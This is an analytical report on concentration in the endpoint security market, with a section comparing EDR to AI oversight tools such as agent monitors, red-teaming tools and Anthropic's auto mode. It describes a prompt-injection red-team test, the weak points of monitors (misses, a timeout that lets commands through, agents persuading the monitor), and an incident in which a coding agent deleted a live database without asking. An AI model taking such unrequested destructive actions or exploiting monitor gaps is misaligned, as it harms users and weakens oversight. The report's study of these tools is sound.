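# Market concentration in endpoint security, and whether AI oversight tools would follow the same path

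## What endpoint security and AI oversight tools do

Endpoint security software protects devices such as laptops, servers and phones. Its main product today is endpoint detection and response (EDR), which records what happens on each device, flags signs of an attack and lets defenders contain it. Two American companies, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, account for about 40% of sales. AI oversight tools are products and services that test, monitor or restrain AI systems. They come from a newer industry, and the large security vendors have begun buying the companies in it.

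In 2021 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to adopt EDR. Its guidance, *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), defines EDR as continuous real-time monitoring and collection of endpoint data, combined with rules-based automated response and analysis. In practice, EDR consists of a program on each endpoint, called the sensor, and the vendor's cloud service. The sensor records which processes start, which files and settings change and which network connections open, and it streams these records, called telemetry, to the cloud service. According to Microsoft, the cloud service for its product, Defender, checks the telemetry against attack behavior and threat data from millions of devices, raises alerts and can start a response. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, has the same two parts, and the company reports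 in its annual *Form 10-K* (2026) that trillions of events pass through its cloud each week.

### One attack, from first process to isolation

A 2026 case at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team, shows the sequence. Microsoft published a timeline of the attack on one of the company's machines. Some time before 9:23 in the morning, a user opened a malicious file that had probably come by email or from a web page. The file started mshta.exe, a genuine Windows program that attackers often abuse, which then fetched a second piece of malicious code from a web address the attacker controlled. A scanner looking for known bad programs would not have flagged mshta.exe, because it is part of Windows.

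The second piece of code ran at 9:23:20. Within the same second, two of Defender's detection engines raised alerts. One flagged the suspicious commands, and the other matched the wider pattern of activity to an attack rather than ordinary use of the tool. By 9:25:02, Defender's automated system had assessed the alerts. Malicious code was already running under the user's account, but only one device was affected and there was no sign of spread, so the system chose to isolate the device. Defender sent the order at 9:25:16, and the machine was off the network twelve seconds later, 128 seconds after the first detection, without anyone at QNET intervening.

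An isolated device stays connected to Microsoft's Defender service, which continues to monitor it, according to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*. The vendor's cloud can therefore cut a customer's computer off from everything except the vendor. Microsoft allows automatic isolation only above a confidence threshold that it holds at 99% precision. That still implies that about one in a hundred automatic isolations hits a healthy device, which is one reason Microsoft builds in a timed release. The QNET story is a vendor's showcase for a feature that Microsoft had put into preview only in May 2026, so it is good evidence of how the product works but poor evidence of how often it works. The technology can also respond in less than two minutes. An older Microsoft account describes an engine on the device that looks for more than 500 attack techniques, sends the chain of processes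 behind any match to the cloud, and receives a verdict within milliseconds.

The customer pays for all this, and the vendor stores the records. Each organization's telemetry goes to what Microsoft calls a private, isolated cloud instance. But according to Microsoft's *Use behavioral blocking*, a detection on one device can lead to blocks on devices in other organizations.

### From antivirus to EDR and XDR

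Antivirus programs, sold since the late 1980s, relied on signatures, which are fingerprints of malicious files that someone has already found and cataloged. An attacker could get past them by slightly changing the file. *The CISO Guide to Endpoint Control and Prevention (ECP)*, by the analyst newsletter softwareanalyst, traces the collapse of that model to malware that changes its own code and to targeted intrusions such as Operation Aurora in 2010, which used code that no catalog contained. Vendors first responded by bundling antivirus with firewalls and device controls. The bundles stopped more attacks but kept no useful record of the ones that got through, and intruders stayed inside networks for months. Endpoint detection and response (EDR), introduced around 2011, added that record. CrowdStrike now reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, only stolen credentials,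 legitimate tools and attackers typing commands by hand. However, CrowdStrike sells the replacement for antivirus, and the figure counts only what its own products caught. Defender still uses signatures as an early layer. The latest step, extended detection and response (XDR), adds data from networks, email, identities and cloud services, so that an analyst can connect an alert on a laptop to the email that set it off.

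### Tools that watch AI systems

EDR is designed on the assumption that anything dangerous on a device will run as a process the operating system can record. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, make that assumption less reliable. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and installs software with the developer's own permissions, and each step may look harmless on its own. The newsletter's analysts conclude that conventional EDR gets only a partial view of this activity. They wrote their guide in partnership with vendors that sell a remedy, but the point about permissions holds regardless of that partnership.

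The research firm Gartner (2025) calls the remedy "guardian agents" and sorts them by function: reviewers check what an AI system produces, monitors track its actions for later follow-up, and protectors adjust or block actions as they happen. Gartner published its first guide to this market in February 2026. A vendor's summary in The Hacker News quotes the guide as finding mainly prototypes and pilots. Gartner's categories cover the tools companies buy to supervise their own AI agents, but leave out the people who examine model developers, the companies that train the models. Sorting by who pays and who is being watched is more useful for studying market power, and gives four kinds of tools plus the work that developers do in-house.

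**Monitors** run alongside AI agents inside companies and flag or block their actions. (This report uses the word more broadly than Gartner does.) One example is Zenity, a startup that the networking company F5 agreed to buy in December 2026. According to *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026), the product maps the AI agents on a company's network and lists the tools and data each can reach. Administrators write rules in ordinary language, and the software checks every action against them. If an action breaks a rule, the software blocks it or shuts down the agent, depending on how serious the breach is.

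**Testing and red-teaming tools** look for faults before release; red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. One widely used tool is Promptfoo. OpenAI, which announced in 2026 that it would buy the company, said that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used it. According to the company-research firm Sacra, the free version runs on the customer's own machine and can test applications built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Some testing tools have no seller. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its testing tool Petri as free, open-source software and has since handed its development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs.

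**Logging and tracing tools** keep records for people to review later, but do not stop anything. For instance, Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps has a preview feature that finds the AI agents customers have built on two of Microsoft's own platforms and collects their audit logs.

**Outside assessors** are third parties that examine a model developer's systems. Anthropic commissioned one such firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack its coding agent, Claude Code, by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each ten times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's safeguards on, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with OpenAI's comparable safeguard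 on. Withholding the scenarios makes the test more credible than one Anthropic wrote itself, but Anthropic still chose the assessor and announced the results.

**In-house monitoring** means that developers monitor their own models. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code with a monitor called auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews potentially harmful commands before they run. The actions it stopped inside the company include a mass shutdown of processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic also supplies auto mode to its customers, at no extra charge on most plans, so the same company provides both the model and its monitor.

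| Kind | Example | Who pays | Who is watched | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Zenity | The company using AI agents | Its AI agents and, through their prompts, its staff | The company decides whether to share; Zenity receives prompts, chat history and tool outputs |
| Testing tool | Promptfoo | The company building an AI application, or nobody for the free version | The application, before release | The company, when it runs the tests on its own machines |
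| Logging tool | Defender for Cloud Apps | The company using AI agents | Its AI agents | Microsoft's service collects the logs for the customer |
| Outside assessor | Trajectory Labs | Anthropic, the developer under test | Anthropic's models and safeguards, with a rival's for comparison | The assessor withheld the scenarios; Anthropic published the results |
| In-house monitoring | Auto mode inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Its own models at work | Anthropic |

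### The same sequence with an AI agent

In April 2026 an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live customer database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) says the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment and, without asking anyone, tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported, so a single call erased both. The disruption lasted 30 hours.

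An EDR sensor on the developer's machine would probably have recorded only a familiar program making a web request with a working access token. A response as fast as the one at QNET would have come about two minutes too late.

A monitor intervenes earlier, before an agent's command runs. Microsoft's documentation describes how this works in Copilot Studio, a service where companies build AI agents and can attach a monitor to them. Suppose an agent is about to call a tool that deletes a database. Copilot Studio first sends the monitor the user's latest prompt and recent chat, the outputs of earlier tools, the identities of the agent and the user, and the proposed command with the agent's stated reason for it. Zenity says it receives the same data when a customer connects its product. The monitor compares the command with the company's rules, one of which might allow this agent to read the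 database but never to change it. Under that rule, the monitor returns "block", the agent stops at once and the user gets a notice. When the monitor returns "allow", the user notices nothing. If it doesn't answer within one second, the command runs anyway unless an administrator has changed the default, so an outage at the monitor's vendor can let every command through.

The planned command corresponds to the new process on the QNET machine, the prompt and chat history to telemetry, and the block to isolation. But the monitor also has to determine whether the user wanted the action, which an EDR product rarely has to do, because deleting a database is sometimes what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real commands in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the monitor let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that the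 engineers examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misinterpreted something the user had said as permission. Anthropic's design also withholds the agent's own explanations from the monitor so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a command, whereas Copilot Studio sends those explanations to the monitor.

People do worse than auto mode at catching dangerous commands, at least when they are clicking through a long series of requests. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor swapped one permission request in each session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode beats constant human approval, but pointed out that it still misses 11%. Auto mode would not have helped PocketOS, because it is part of Claude Code and PocketOS was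 running Claude inside another company's product.

Because AI oversight tools work much like endpoint security tools, the economics of the two markets might be similar too. The usual explanation for concentration in endpoint security is that vendors learn from their customers' pooled data, sell add-on products to buyers who already have the sensor, and acquire smaller rivals. A vendor of AI monitors also receives records from many customers, runs its software inside their systems, and can be acquired by a larger vendor. These similarities are the basis for the argument that a few vendors will come to dominate AI oversight in the same way.

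Endpoint tools mostly guard the buyer against outsiders, and a buyer under attack wants to know. A company that uses Zenity to monitor its own AI agents is in nearly the same position. Trajectory Labs, by contrast, was judging the models of the company that hired it, and an in-house monitor reports to the developer whose model it has caught misbehaving. In both cases, an unfavorable finding is bad news for whoever pays for the work or grants access to the model.

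## How concentrated the endpoint security market is

CrowdStrike and Microsoft together hold 40% of endpoint security sales. That share alone doesn't show whether the market is concentrated, because the other 60% could be split among dozens of small companies or just three large ones. The answer also depends on what counts as endpoint security, which the research firms IDC and Gartner define differently.

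### Measures and thresholds

The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined market share of the largest few sellers. A four-firm ratio of 50% means that the top four make half of all sales. The ratio doesn't show how the leaders divide their half or how many companies compete for the rest.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes both into account. It is the sum of the squares of every seller's percentage share. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, which produce 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600 points. Squaring gives large sellers extra weight, so one firm with 20% adds 400 points, while ten firms with 2% each add 40 in total. The index is close to zero when there are many small sellers and reaches 10,000 when there is only one seller.

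American antitrust agencies consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. A market split equally among six firms has 1,667 points, just below the upper threshold, while one split among five has 2,000. Under *Guideline 1* of the U.S. Department of Justice's 2023 Merger Guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of sales. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' shares, so a firm with 20% that buys one with 5% adds 200 points (2 × 20 × 5).

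The thresholds are a policy choice. The agencies set the upper threshold at 1,800 in 1982 and raised it in 2010. The 2023 guidelines lowered it from 2,500 back to 1,800, as the law firm Paul Hastings noted. The second Trump administration has kept those guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026).

An oligopoly is a market with a few sellers large enough that each must consider what the others do. There is no official numerical cutoff. In a tight oligopoly, a few firms make most of the sales and can expect to keep them, which lets them keep prices up without an explicit agreement. In a loose oligopoly, the leaders watch each other but also worry about smaller rivals and newcomers. Telling the two apart requires both market shares and evidence of how firms and customers behave.

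### Market shares since 2019

IDC's broadest category, the corporate market, covers endpoint security sold to companies and public bodies. Most of it is what IDC calls modern endpoint security, which protects computers and mobile devices and includes EDR. The rest is mainly server security. Gartner's market is closer to the modern endpoint category, but *Magic Quadrant for Endpoint Protection Platforms* (Mirolyubov and Mishra, 2025) includes servers "in some cases".

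In 2020, the corporate market had no clear leader. *Worldwide Corporate Endpoint Security Market Shares, 2020* (Suby, 2021) put Trend Micro first with 10.5%, followed by CrowdStrike (9.2%), McAfee (9.1%), Symantec (7.9%) and Microsoft (7.5%). The top five's combined share had fallen slightly, from 44.8% of sales in 2019 to 44.1%. By 2022, Microsoft had 18.9% and CrowdStrike 15.1%, and no other company had more than 7.6% (Suby, 2023, *Worldwide Corporate Endpoint Security Market Shares, 2022*).

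The modern endpoint category is more concentrated, and its leaders changed places within months. *Worldwide Modern Endpoint Security Market Shares, July 2021–June 2022* (Suby, 2023) gives CrowdStrike 17.7% of the market and Microsoft 16.4%. Over the full calendar year, Microsoft led with 22.4% to CrowdStrike's 17.8%.

| IDC market | Period | Largest seller | Second largest | Top two together | HHI, calculated from IDC's shares |
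|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | 2020 | Trend Micro, 10.5% | CrowdStrike, 9.2% | 19.7% | about 520 |
| Corporate | 2022 | Microsoft, 18.9% | CrowdStrike, 15.1% | 34.0% | about 780 |
| Modern endpoint | 2020 | CrowdStrike, 12.2% | Microsoft, 10.1% | 22.3% | about 580 |
| Modern endpoint | Year to June 2022 | CrowdStrike, 17.7% | Microsoft, 16.4% | 34.1% | 790 to 860 |
| Modern endpoint | 2022 | Microsoft, 22.4% | CrowdStrike, 17.8% | 40.2% | about 990 |
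| Server | 2022 | Trend Micro, 15.1% | Palo Alto Networks, 7.1% | 22.2% | about 500 |

The two corporate rows aren't exactly comparable, because in 2020 IDC also counted tools that stop data leaks, worth about 6% of the total, and by 2022 it had dropped them as a separate category. In the server row, Microsoft and CrowdStrike together had less than 12% of the market in 2022, so their lead depended on laptops and other personal devices.

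Suby, using IDC's figures, reports that the six largest corporate vendors raised their combined share from 48.7% in 2021 to 55.2% in 2022. But 48.7% is the 2021 share of the six vendors that were largest in 2022. The six largest in 2021 included Broadcom, Symantec's owner, instead of Palo Alto Networks, and they held 50.5%. The top-six share therefore rose by 4.7 points rather than 6.5. All of the increase came from Microsoft and CrowdStrike, which together gained 9.8 points, while the combined share of the other four vendors in each year's top six fell from 26.3% to 21.2%.

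Microsoft's share has continued to grow. Citing IDC, Microsoft puts its share of modern endpoint sales at 25.8% in 2023 and calls this a "40.7% increase in share". A rise from 22.4% to 25.8% is only a 15% increase, so the 40.7% is probably revenue growth. For 2024, Microsoft gives its IDC share as 28.6%, with sales up 28.2%, which would mean the whole market grew by about 16% that year.

Gartner estimates that CrowdStrike and Microsoft together have about 40% of an $18 billion market in 2026, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Gartner names 6 'leaders' in $18bn endpoint protection market. Who are they?* (2026). IDC's figures suggest a higher share. If CrowdStrike had merely kept its 17.8%, the pair would have held about 46% of IDC's market in 2024. The gap more likely comes from differences in how Gartner and IDC define the market and estimate revenue than from lost sales, which is a good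 reason not to combine their figures into one trend.

In its coverage of Gartner's 2024 report, the trade publication MSSP Alert gave Microsoft a 40.2% share and CrowdStrike 14.2%. Those two shares alone contribute about 1,818 points to the HHI, which would change the overall assessment by making the market highly concentrated regardless of the other sellers' shares. However, the 40.2% figure is too much of an outlier to rely on. It is far above IDC's figures for Microsoft in 2023 and 2024, and is about what Gartner now gives the two companies combined. It may measure something other than revenue, such as protected devices.

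### What Microsoft's share measures

Microsoft is the hardest company to place in these tables because it sells much of its security software as part of other products. In the 2020 figures, IDC counted only Microsoft's EDR product and assigned no revenue to its antivirus program, which comes with Windows, although it counted rivals' sales of comparable protection. Microsoft therefore protected more devices than its 7.5% share of revenue suggests. Still, in two IDC surveys that year, one of smaller and one of larger organizations, only 8% named Microsoft as their main endpoint security vendor.

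Then, in January 2022, Microsoft added a basic version of Defender for Endpoint, at no extra charge, to Microsoft 365 E3, a software subscription that many companies already had. Suby lists this among the main reasons for Microsoft's gains that year, when its corporate endpoint revenue rose from $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion. But customers pay no separate price for a product included in a subscription, so an analyst has to decide how much of the subscription revenue to credit to security. Some of Microsoft's rise may come from that decision. Counting devices would avoid this problem, but it would not distinguish companies that chose Defender after a trial from those that never replaced it.

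Exchange rates distort the 2022 shares as well. The strong dollar reduced the measured revenue of companies that sell mostly outside the United States, such as the Slovak vendor ESET. Its sales in the year to June 2022 grew 3.5% in dollars but 7.3% at constant exchange rates. The strong dollar can't explain Microsoft's gains, since Microsoft was among the vendors that lost most from the conversion.

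### How the rest of the market changes the HHI

Suppose two firms share 40% of a market equally. Each adds 20² = 400 points, for a total of 800. That is the minimum, because any uneven split adds more. A split of 30% and 10%, for example, would give 1,000. The other 60% can add very little or more than the two leaders combined, depending on how it is divided. Every number in the following table is an assumption except the 40%.

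| Who makes the other 60% of sales | Points they add | Total HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty firms with 1% each | 60 | 860 |
| Twelve firms with 5% each | 300 | 1,100 |
| Four firms with 15% each | 900 | 1,700 |
| Three firms with 20% each | 1,200 | 2,000 |

A market in which two sellers hold a combined 40% can be unconcentrated or highly concentrated. In IDC's 2022 figures for modern endpoint security, for example, Microsoft and CrowdStrike together held 40.2% and contributed 819 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The other sellers added only about 170 points, because none had more than 6.7% of the market. The total of about 990 was just below the threshold for moderate concentration.

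By 2024 the market had probably crossed that line. Microsoft's 28.6% share alone adds 818 points, as much as the two leaders together added in 2022. If CrowdStrike still had 17.8% and all the other sellers shrank in proportion, the total would be about 1,270. For the total to reach 1,800 under the same assumption about the other sellers, CrowdStrike would have needed about 30% of the market. Nothing in IDC's or Gartner's figures suggests that it is close to that.

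Under the merger test, at the 2022 shares, CrowdStrike could have bought SentinelOne, a fast-growing rival with 3.4%, without triggering the presumption. The deal would have added 121 points, but the market would have stayed near 1,100 and the combined firm would have had about 21%. Microsoft, with 28.6%, would have triggered the presumption by buying any rival with 1.8% or more, because the deal would have taken it past 30% and added more than 100 points. These results assume that the agencies would accept IDC's definition of the market, which they are free to reject. The test also counts only sales in the market where the companies compete, so CrowdStrike's planned purchase of Zscaler, whose main business is network security, might barely change the result.

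### Whether "oligopoly" is the right word

IDC itself describes the market differently. In its *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025), research director Mike Jude says that endpoint protection "remains fragmented" and that "no vendor dominates". A market with no dominant vendor can still be an oligopoly if it has several large sellers, but "fragmented" is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's 28.6% share. IDC calls the market fragmented because market shares differ across seven customer-size groups, which range from organizations with fewer than 100 protected devices to those with more than 10,000.

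But overall market shares can hide concentration within customer groups. In a market split equally between big and small companies, one vendor might have half the sales to big companies and none to small ones, and another might have the reverse. Each would have a moderate-looking 25% of total sales, but every customer would belong to a group where one vendor has half the sales. The leading vendor would add 2,500 points to the HHI within each group, but the two vendors together would add only 1,250 to the overall HHI.

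Endpoint vendors do specialize by customer size, though less clearly. Palo Alto Networks focuses on large enterprises, ESET reaches mainly small and midsize businesses through resellers, and Microsoft designed a separate product for companies with up to 300 users. A hospital network with 20,000 laptops and a dentist's office with ten probably have different realistic choices.

A buyer's location narrows the list of vendors further. ESET stopped selling in Russia and Belarus after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and it has won European Union customers who were replacing the Russian vendor Kaspersky. More recently, Gartner criticized CrowdStrike for offering few choices of cloud location outside the United States and Germany, a problem for buyers who must keep their data in their own country. Worldwide market shares average over all these buyers, so they may understate the concentration some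 of them face.

Gartner has named the same six endpoint security vendors "Leaders" every year since 2023: CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Sophos and Trend Micro (now listed as TrendAI). This suggests that the same companies keep making products that Gartner's analysts rate highly. But the title is a poor guide to size, because it is based on Gartner's view of a vendor's execution and strategy. SentinelOne, for example, had only 3.4% of modern endpoint sales in 2022.

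The decline of the previous leaders is the best evidence against a tight oligopoly. In 2019 Symantec and McAfee were the two largest sellers of modern endpoint security, with market shares of 10.3% and 10.2%. CrowdStrike had 7.9% and Microsoft 6.0%. CrowdStrike took first place in 2020, and by 2022 Symantec's business, now part of Broadcom, had fallen to 2.8%. McAfee's corporate business was sold in 2021 and became part of a new company, Trellix. Trellix had 6.7% in 2022, even though it also included products from FireEye, another security company.

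Some of Symantec's reported decline came from accounting rules. When Broadcom bought the business in 2019, it had to revalue payments that customers had already made for future service, which lowered the revenue it could report in 2020. IDC couldn't tell how much of that year's $202 million drop in corporate endpoint revenue this explained. But rivals were also winning Symantec's customers, particularly the smaller ones that Broadcom had made less of a priority, and McAfee lost share without any such accounting change.

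The market's earlier leaders lost their position while customers were moving from antivirus to EDR. CrowdStrike, which had built its product around the cloud from the start, roughly doubled its market share in 2019. Since 2020, CrowdStrike and Microsoft have held the top two places in IDC's modern endpoint tables, but they have not yet had to defend that lead through a comparable change in technology. Gartner now expects AI adoption and demands for national control over suppliers to disrupt the market again.

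### Evidence of market power

Concentration matters mainly because it can give sellers market power, the ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing enough customers to make that unprofitable. But the only two firms in a market can still compete fiercely, and a firm with a modest share can have a lot of power over customers who find it hard to leave.

The little pricing evidence available doesn't show much pricing power. In the quarter to January 2021, CrowdStrike's subscription revenue was about $24,800 per customer, down slightly from $25,600 a year earlier, even though the share of customers with at least four of its add-on products, or modules, rose from 50% to 63%. Suby cautions that CrowdStrike was also adding smaller companies, which pulls the average down. Over the two years to January 2023, revenue per customer rose, but so did the share of customers with six or more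 modules, from 24% to 39%. These figures don't show how the price of the same product changed for the same customer.

CrowdStrike's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was rising steadily in 2020. Market power could explain the rise, but so could a cloud service spreading its costs over more customers.

A December 2022 IDC survey of 1,015 North American organizations is more suggestive. Only a small percentage of those that had changed their main endpoint protection vendor said they did it for a lower price. The most common reason was better protection, with more attacks blocked and fewer false alarms. If buyers care that little about price, a vendor with an effective product could charge more and keep most of them. But this result leaves out organizations that threatened to leave and got a discount. Competitors' prices may also have been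 too similar to make switching worthwhile. Suby also found that customers were starting to ask whether EDR had reduced their risk enough to justify the extra cost, which would make price increases harder.

Smaller companies' prospects look worst when they try to enter the market. Cybereason, founded as an EDR specialist, had raised $825 million from investors by April 2023. It had 2.0% of modern endpoint sales in 2022, and in 2026 Gartner dropped it from its ratings, along with Cisco. The advisory firm Spotlight AR noted that Gartner added no vendors in 2024. This is only weak evidence that entry is difficult, because Gartner has its own criteria for inclusion. A smaller rival can grow quickly. SentinelOne's corporate endpoint revenue rose by 84.5% in 2022, but it ended the year with only 3.0% of that market.

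On balance, endpoint security is a loose oligopoly that is becoming more concentrated. Two firms lead by a wide margin, and new competitors struggle to reach even a few percent of the market. But the HHI is probably still well below 1,800, more than half of sales go to other companies, and there is no clear evidence that the leaders can raise prices at will. Almost all of the concentration has appeared since 2020. Any explanation for it also has to account for why Symantec and McAfee lost their lead, even though they entered the EDR era with the most sales.

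## Shared telemetry and data network effects

CrowdStrike and Microsoft both attribute part of their products' quality to the volume of data their customers send them. CrowdStrike makes the claim more directly, in its annual report for the fiscal year ended January 2026. According to the report, the company's sensors send customers' telemetry to its cloud, the telemetry trains its detection models, and the improved models protect every customer, "creating a powerful network effect". Microsoft writes that Defender draws on 84 trillion signals a day when it contains an attack in progress.

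Economists say a product has a data network effect when it gets better for each customer because the vendor learns from other customers' data. A strong effect could explain why the endpoint market is concentrating. The biggest vendor would have the best detection, win more customers, collect more data and pull further ahead, while a newcomer would never see enough attacks to catch up.

A data network effect requires that more data produce noticeably better protection and that better protection bring in customers. Better protection seems to win customers, since it was the most common reason for changing vendors in IDC's 2022 survey. Whether more data produces better protection is harder to establish, and the vendors' own numbers provide little evidence.

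Microsoft's count rose from 65 trillion signals a day in 2023 to 78 trillion in the year to June 2024, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day as threat actors collaborate*. By October 2025 it had passed 100 trillion, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). These totals may not all cover the same things, because Microsoft attributes the 84 trillion to Defender and the 100 trillion to the whole company. CrowdStrike counts only trillions of events a week, but each vendor decides what to record as an event, so the counts don't show how much Falcon catches compared with Defender. For example, a sensor that logged every file a program opened, instead of only the files it changed, would multiply the count without catching more attackers.

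### A model of learning from customer data

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright work out when a data advantage lasts. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete on price for the same customers in every period. A product's value to a customer has two parts: v, its value without any customer data, and f(N), the value the firm has added by learning from N periods of past sales. The firm's learning curve, f, never falls and, in the basic version of the model, eventually reaches a ceiling.

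The model separates learning across customers from learning within one customer. Google Maps learns across customers, because one driver's speed improves the traffic forecast for everyone. A smart thermostat learns mostly within one customer, because a household's habits are useful only to that household. Endpoint security involves both kinds of learning. A new attack technique recorded at one company helps the vendor protect the others, but knowing that one bank's payroll program runs an odd-looking script every Friday prevents false alarms only at that bank. This second kind of learning creates a switching cost but no network effect, because it makes existing customers reluctant to leave without attracting new ones.

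Some of the benefits that vendors claim for large volumes of data depend little on pooling data across customers. For example, Microsoft (2026) recommends that defenders correlate endpoint, identity, email and cloud records, because the combination can reveal attacks that no single source would. This benefit comes from collecting many kinds of data about one organization, so a vendor with ten customers could offer it too if it had access to all those records.

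In Hagiu and Wright's model, the firm with more data doesn't always win. Each firm will sell at a loss today if the data it gains will make its product more valuable later, so the whole future of its learning curve counts. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that firms give to next period's money relative to this period's. The entrant wins if

v(entrant) + L(entrant) ≥ v(incumbent) + L(incumbent)

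where each firm's L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N+1) + δ²f(N+2) + …]. L is a weighted average of what learning would add to the firm's product, now and in every later period, if the firm kept winning. Distant periods get less weight.

Suppose the two products would be equally good without data. The incumbent has learned all it can, and its data adds 10 in every period, so its L is 10. The entrant's data adds nothing in the first period, 6 in the second and 12 from the third period on, because the entrant has found a better way to learn. If δ is 0.9, the entrant's L is 0.1 × 0 + 0.09 × 6 + 0.81 × 12 = 10.26, and it wins despite starting with no data. If δ is 0.8, its L is 8.64 and the incumbent stays ahead, so an entrant with a better method also needs patient investors.

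Something like this may have happened in endpoint security. Symantec and McAfee had the most sales in 2019 and presumably received data from more companies than CrowdStrike did. If the size of the pool had been decisive, they should have pulled further ahead. Much of their data probably came from products designed to recognize malicious files, whereas CrowdStrike recorded behavior, which may have taught it more about the attacks customers had come to fear. CrowdStrike's product may also have been better for reasons unrelated to data, which would mean a higher v. Either way, a large stock of customer data didn't keep the old leaders ahead when the technology changed.

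Unlike the real market, the model has only two firms, one of them wins every customer in each period, and buyers know exactly how good both products are. It is therefore more useful for working out what strengthens or weakens a data advantage than for predicting market shares.

How well a data advantage protects the market leader depends partly on the shape of the learning curve. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Is knowledge power?*, compare a curve that rises steeply and then flattens with a straight line that reaches the same height. The curve that flattens gives the leader less protection, because an entrant can get most of the benefit from a modest number of customers. Smart thermostats, for example, learn a household's preferences quickly, and Nest, which made the first one, now has several serious competitors. A lead also erodes faster when data goes out of date quickly.

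The best argument for very large data pools is that they help with what Hagiu and Wright call edge cases, rare situations that matter a lot. A driver-assistance system can reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data but needs far more to reach 99%, and lives depend on those last few points. Similarly, many endpoint security products can stop common malware, so a vendor stands out by catching rare intrusions. But attackers keep changing their methods, so a vendor must keep collecting new data just to maintain the same level of protection.

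### Why data effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects

In an ordinary network effect, people value a product because they want to deal with its other users, as on a marketplace or a social network. *Data-enabled learning* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) gives four reasons why data network effects are usually weaker. These apply to endpoint security to different degrees.

A firm that lacks customer data can often buy data elsewhere or write better algorithms, whereas a new marketplace has no substitute for buyers and sellers. A new security company can subscribe to lists of known malicious files and addresses, or set up honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attackers. It would have a harder time buying detailed records of how intruders move through real companies' networks.

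**The benefits of more data run out.** Many products learn most of what they can from relatively few customers, and sometimes a handful of large business customers can supply all the data a firm needs. One bank with 100,000 laptops could generate as much telemetry as a thousand companies with 100 laptops each. But this argument is weaker in security, because a vendor needs variety as well as volume, and the bank's data would show only the attacks on that bank.

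**Customers rarely choose a product with data network effects because they expect others to choose it.** People buying a game console think about which one their friends will buy, and such expectations usually favor the incumbent. The benefit of other customers' data is less obvious, so buyers tend to compare the products as they are today. Hagiu and Wright think this is especially true of consumers. But endpoint security buyers are companies, and CrowdStrike advertises the data effect to them.

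Expectations matter more when a product learns both across customers and within each one, as endpoint security does. In the 2020 model, this combination creates a true network effect even if the product is free and anyone can switch. Buyers know that leaving will become less attractive as the product adapts to them, so they have a reason to pick the vendor whose product will keep improving with other customers' data. All the buyers may then stay with the incumbent even though they would be better off if they all moved to the entrant.

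**Learning from data takes continuous work.** Security data is of little use until specialists clean it, label it and build detections from it. Craigslist is different because its buyers and sellers keep attracting each other even if the company leaves its website alone. CrowdStrike reports that its threat-intelligence and incident-response work constantly labels and validates its data. A large vendor can spread the cost of specialists over more customers. This is an ordinary economy of scale, though outsiders could easily mistake it for a data network effect. A well-funded newcomer could overcome it by hiring its own specialists.

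### How scale affects the chance of seeing an attack

A simple probability calculation gives a rough idea of how much a larger customer base could help. Suppose an attack has hit k organizations, and a vendor serves a share s of all organizations. The vendor has missed the attack only if it serves none of the victims. If each victim is an independent random draw, this happens with probability (1 − s)^k, so the vendor has seen the attack at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k.

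| Organizations already hit | Vendor serving 20% | Vendor serving 2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| 3 | 49% | 6% | 43 points |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 71 points |
| 30 | 99.9% | 45% | 54 points |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 87% | 13 points |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 99.8% | less than 1 point |

Scale therefore matters most for fairly rare attacks. The gap between the two vendors' chances of seeing an attack, in percentage points, is widest at about a dozen victims. Even the large vendor will usually miss an attack aimed at a single organization, and both vendors will see one that hits hundreds. On average, the large vendor first sees an attack at the fifth victim and the small vendor at the fiftieth. The small vendor's customers are exposed for much longer if attackers need six months to reach fifty organizations, but only slightly longer if a self-spreading program reaches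 that many in ten minutes.

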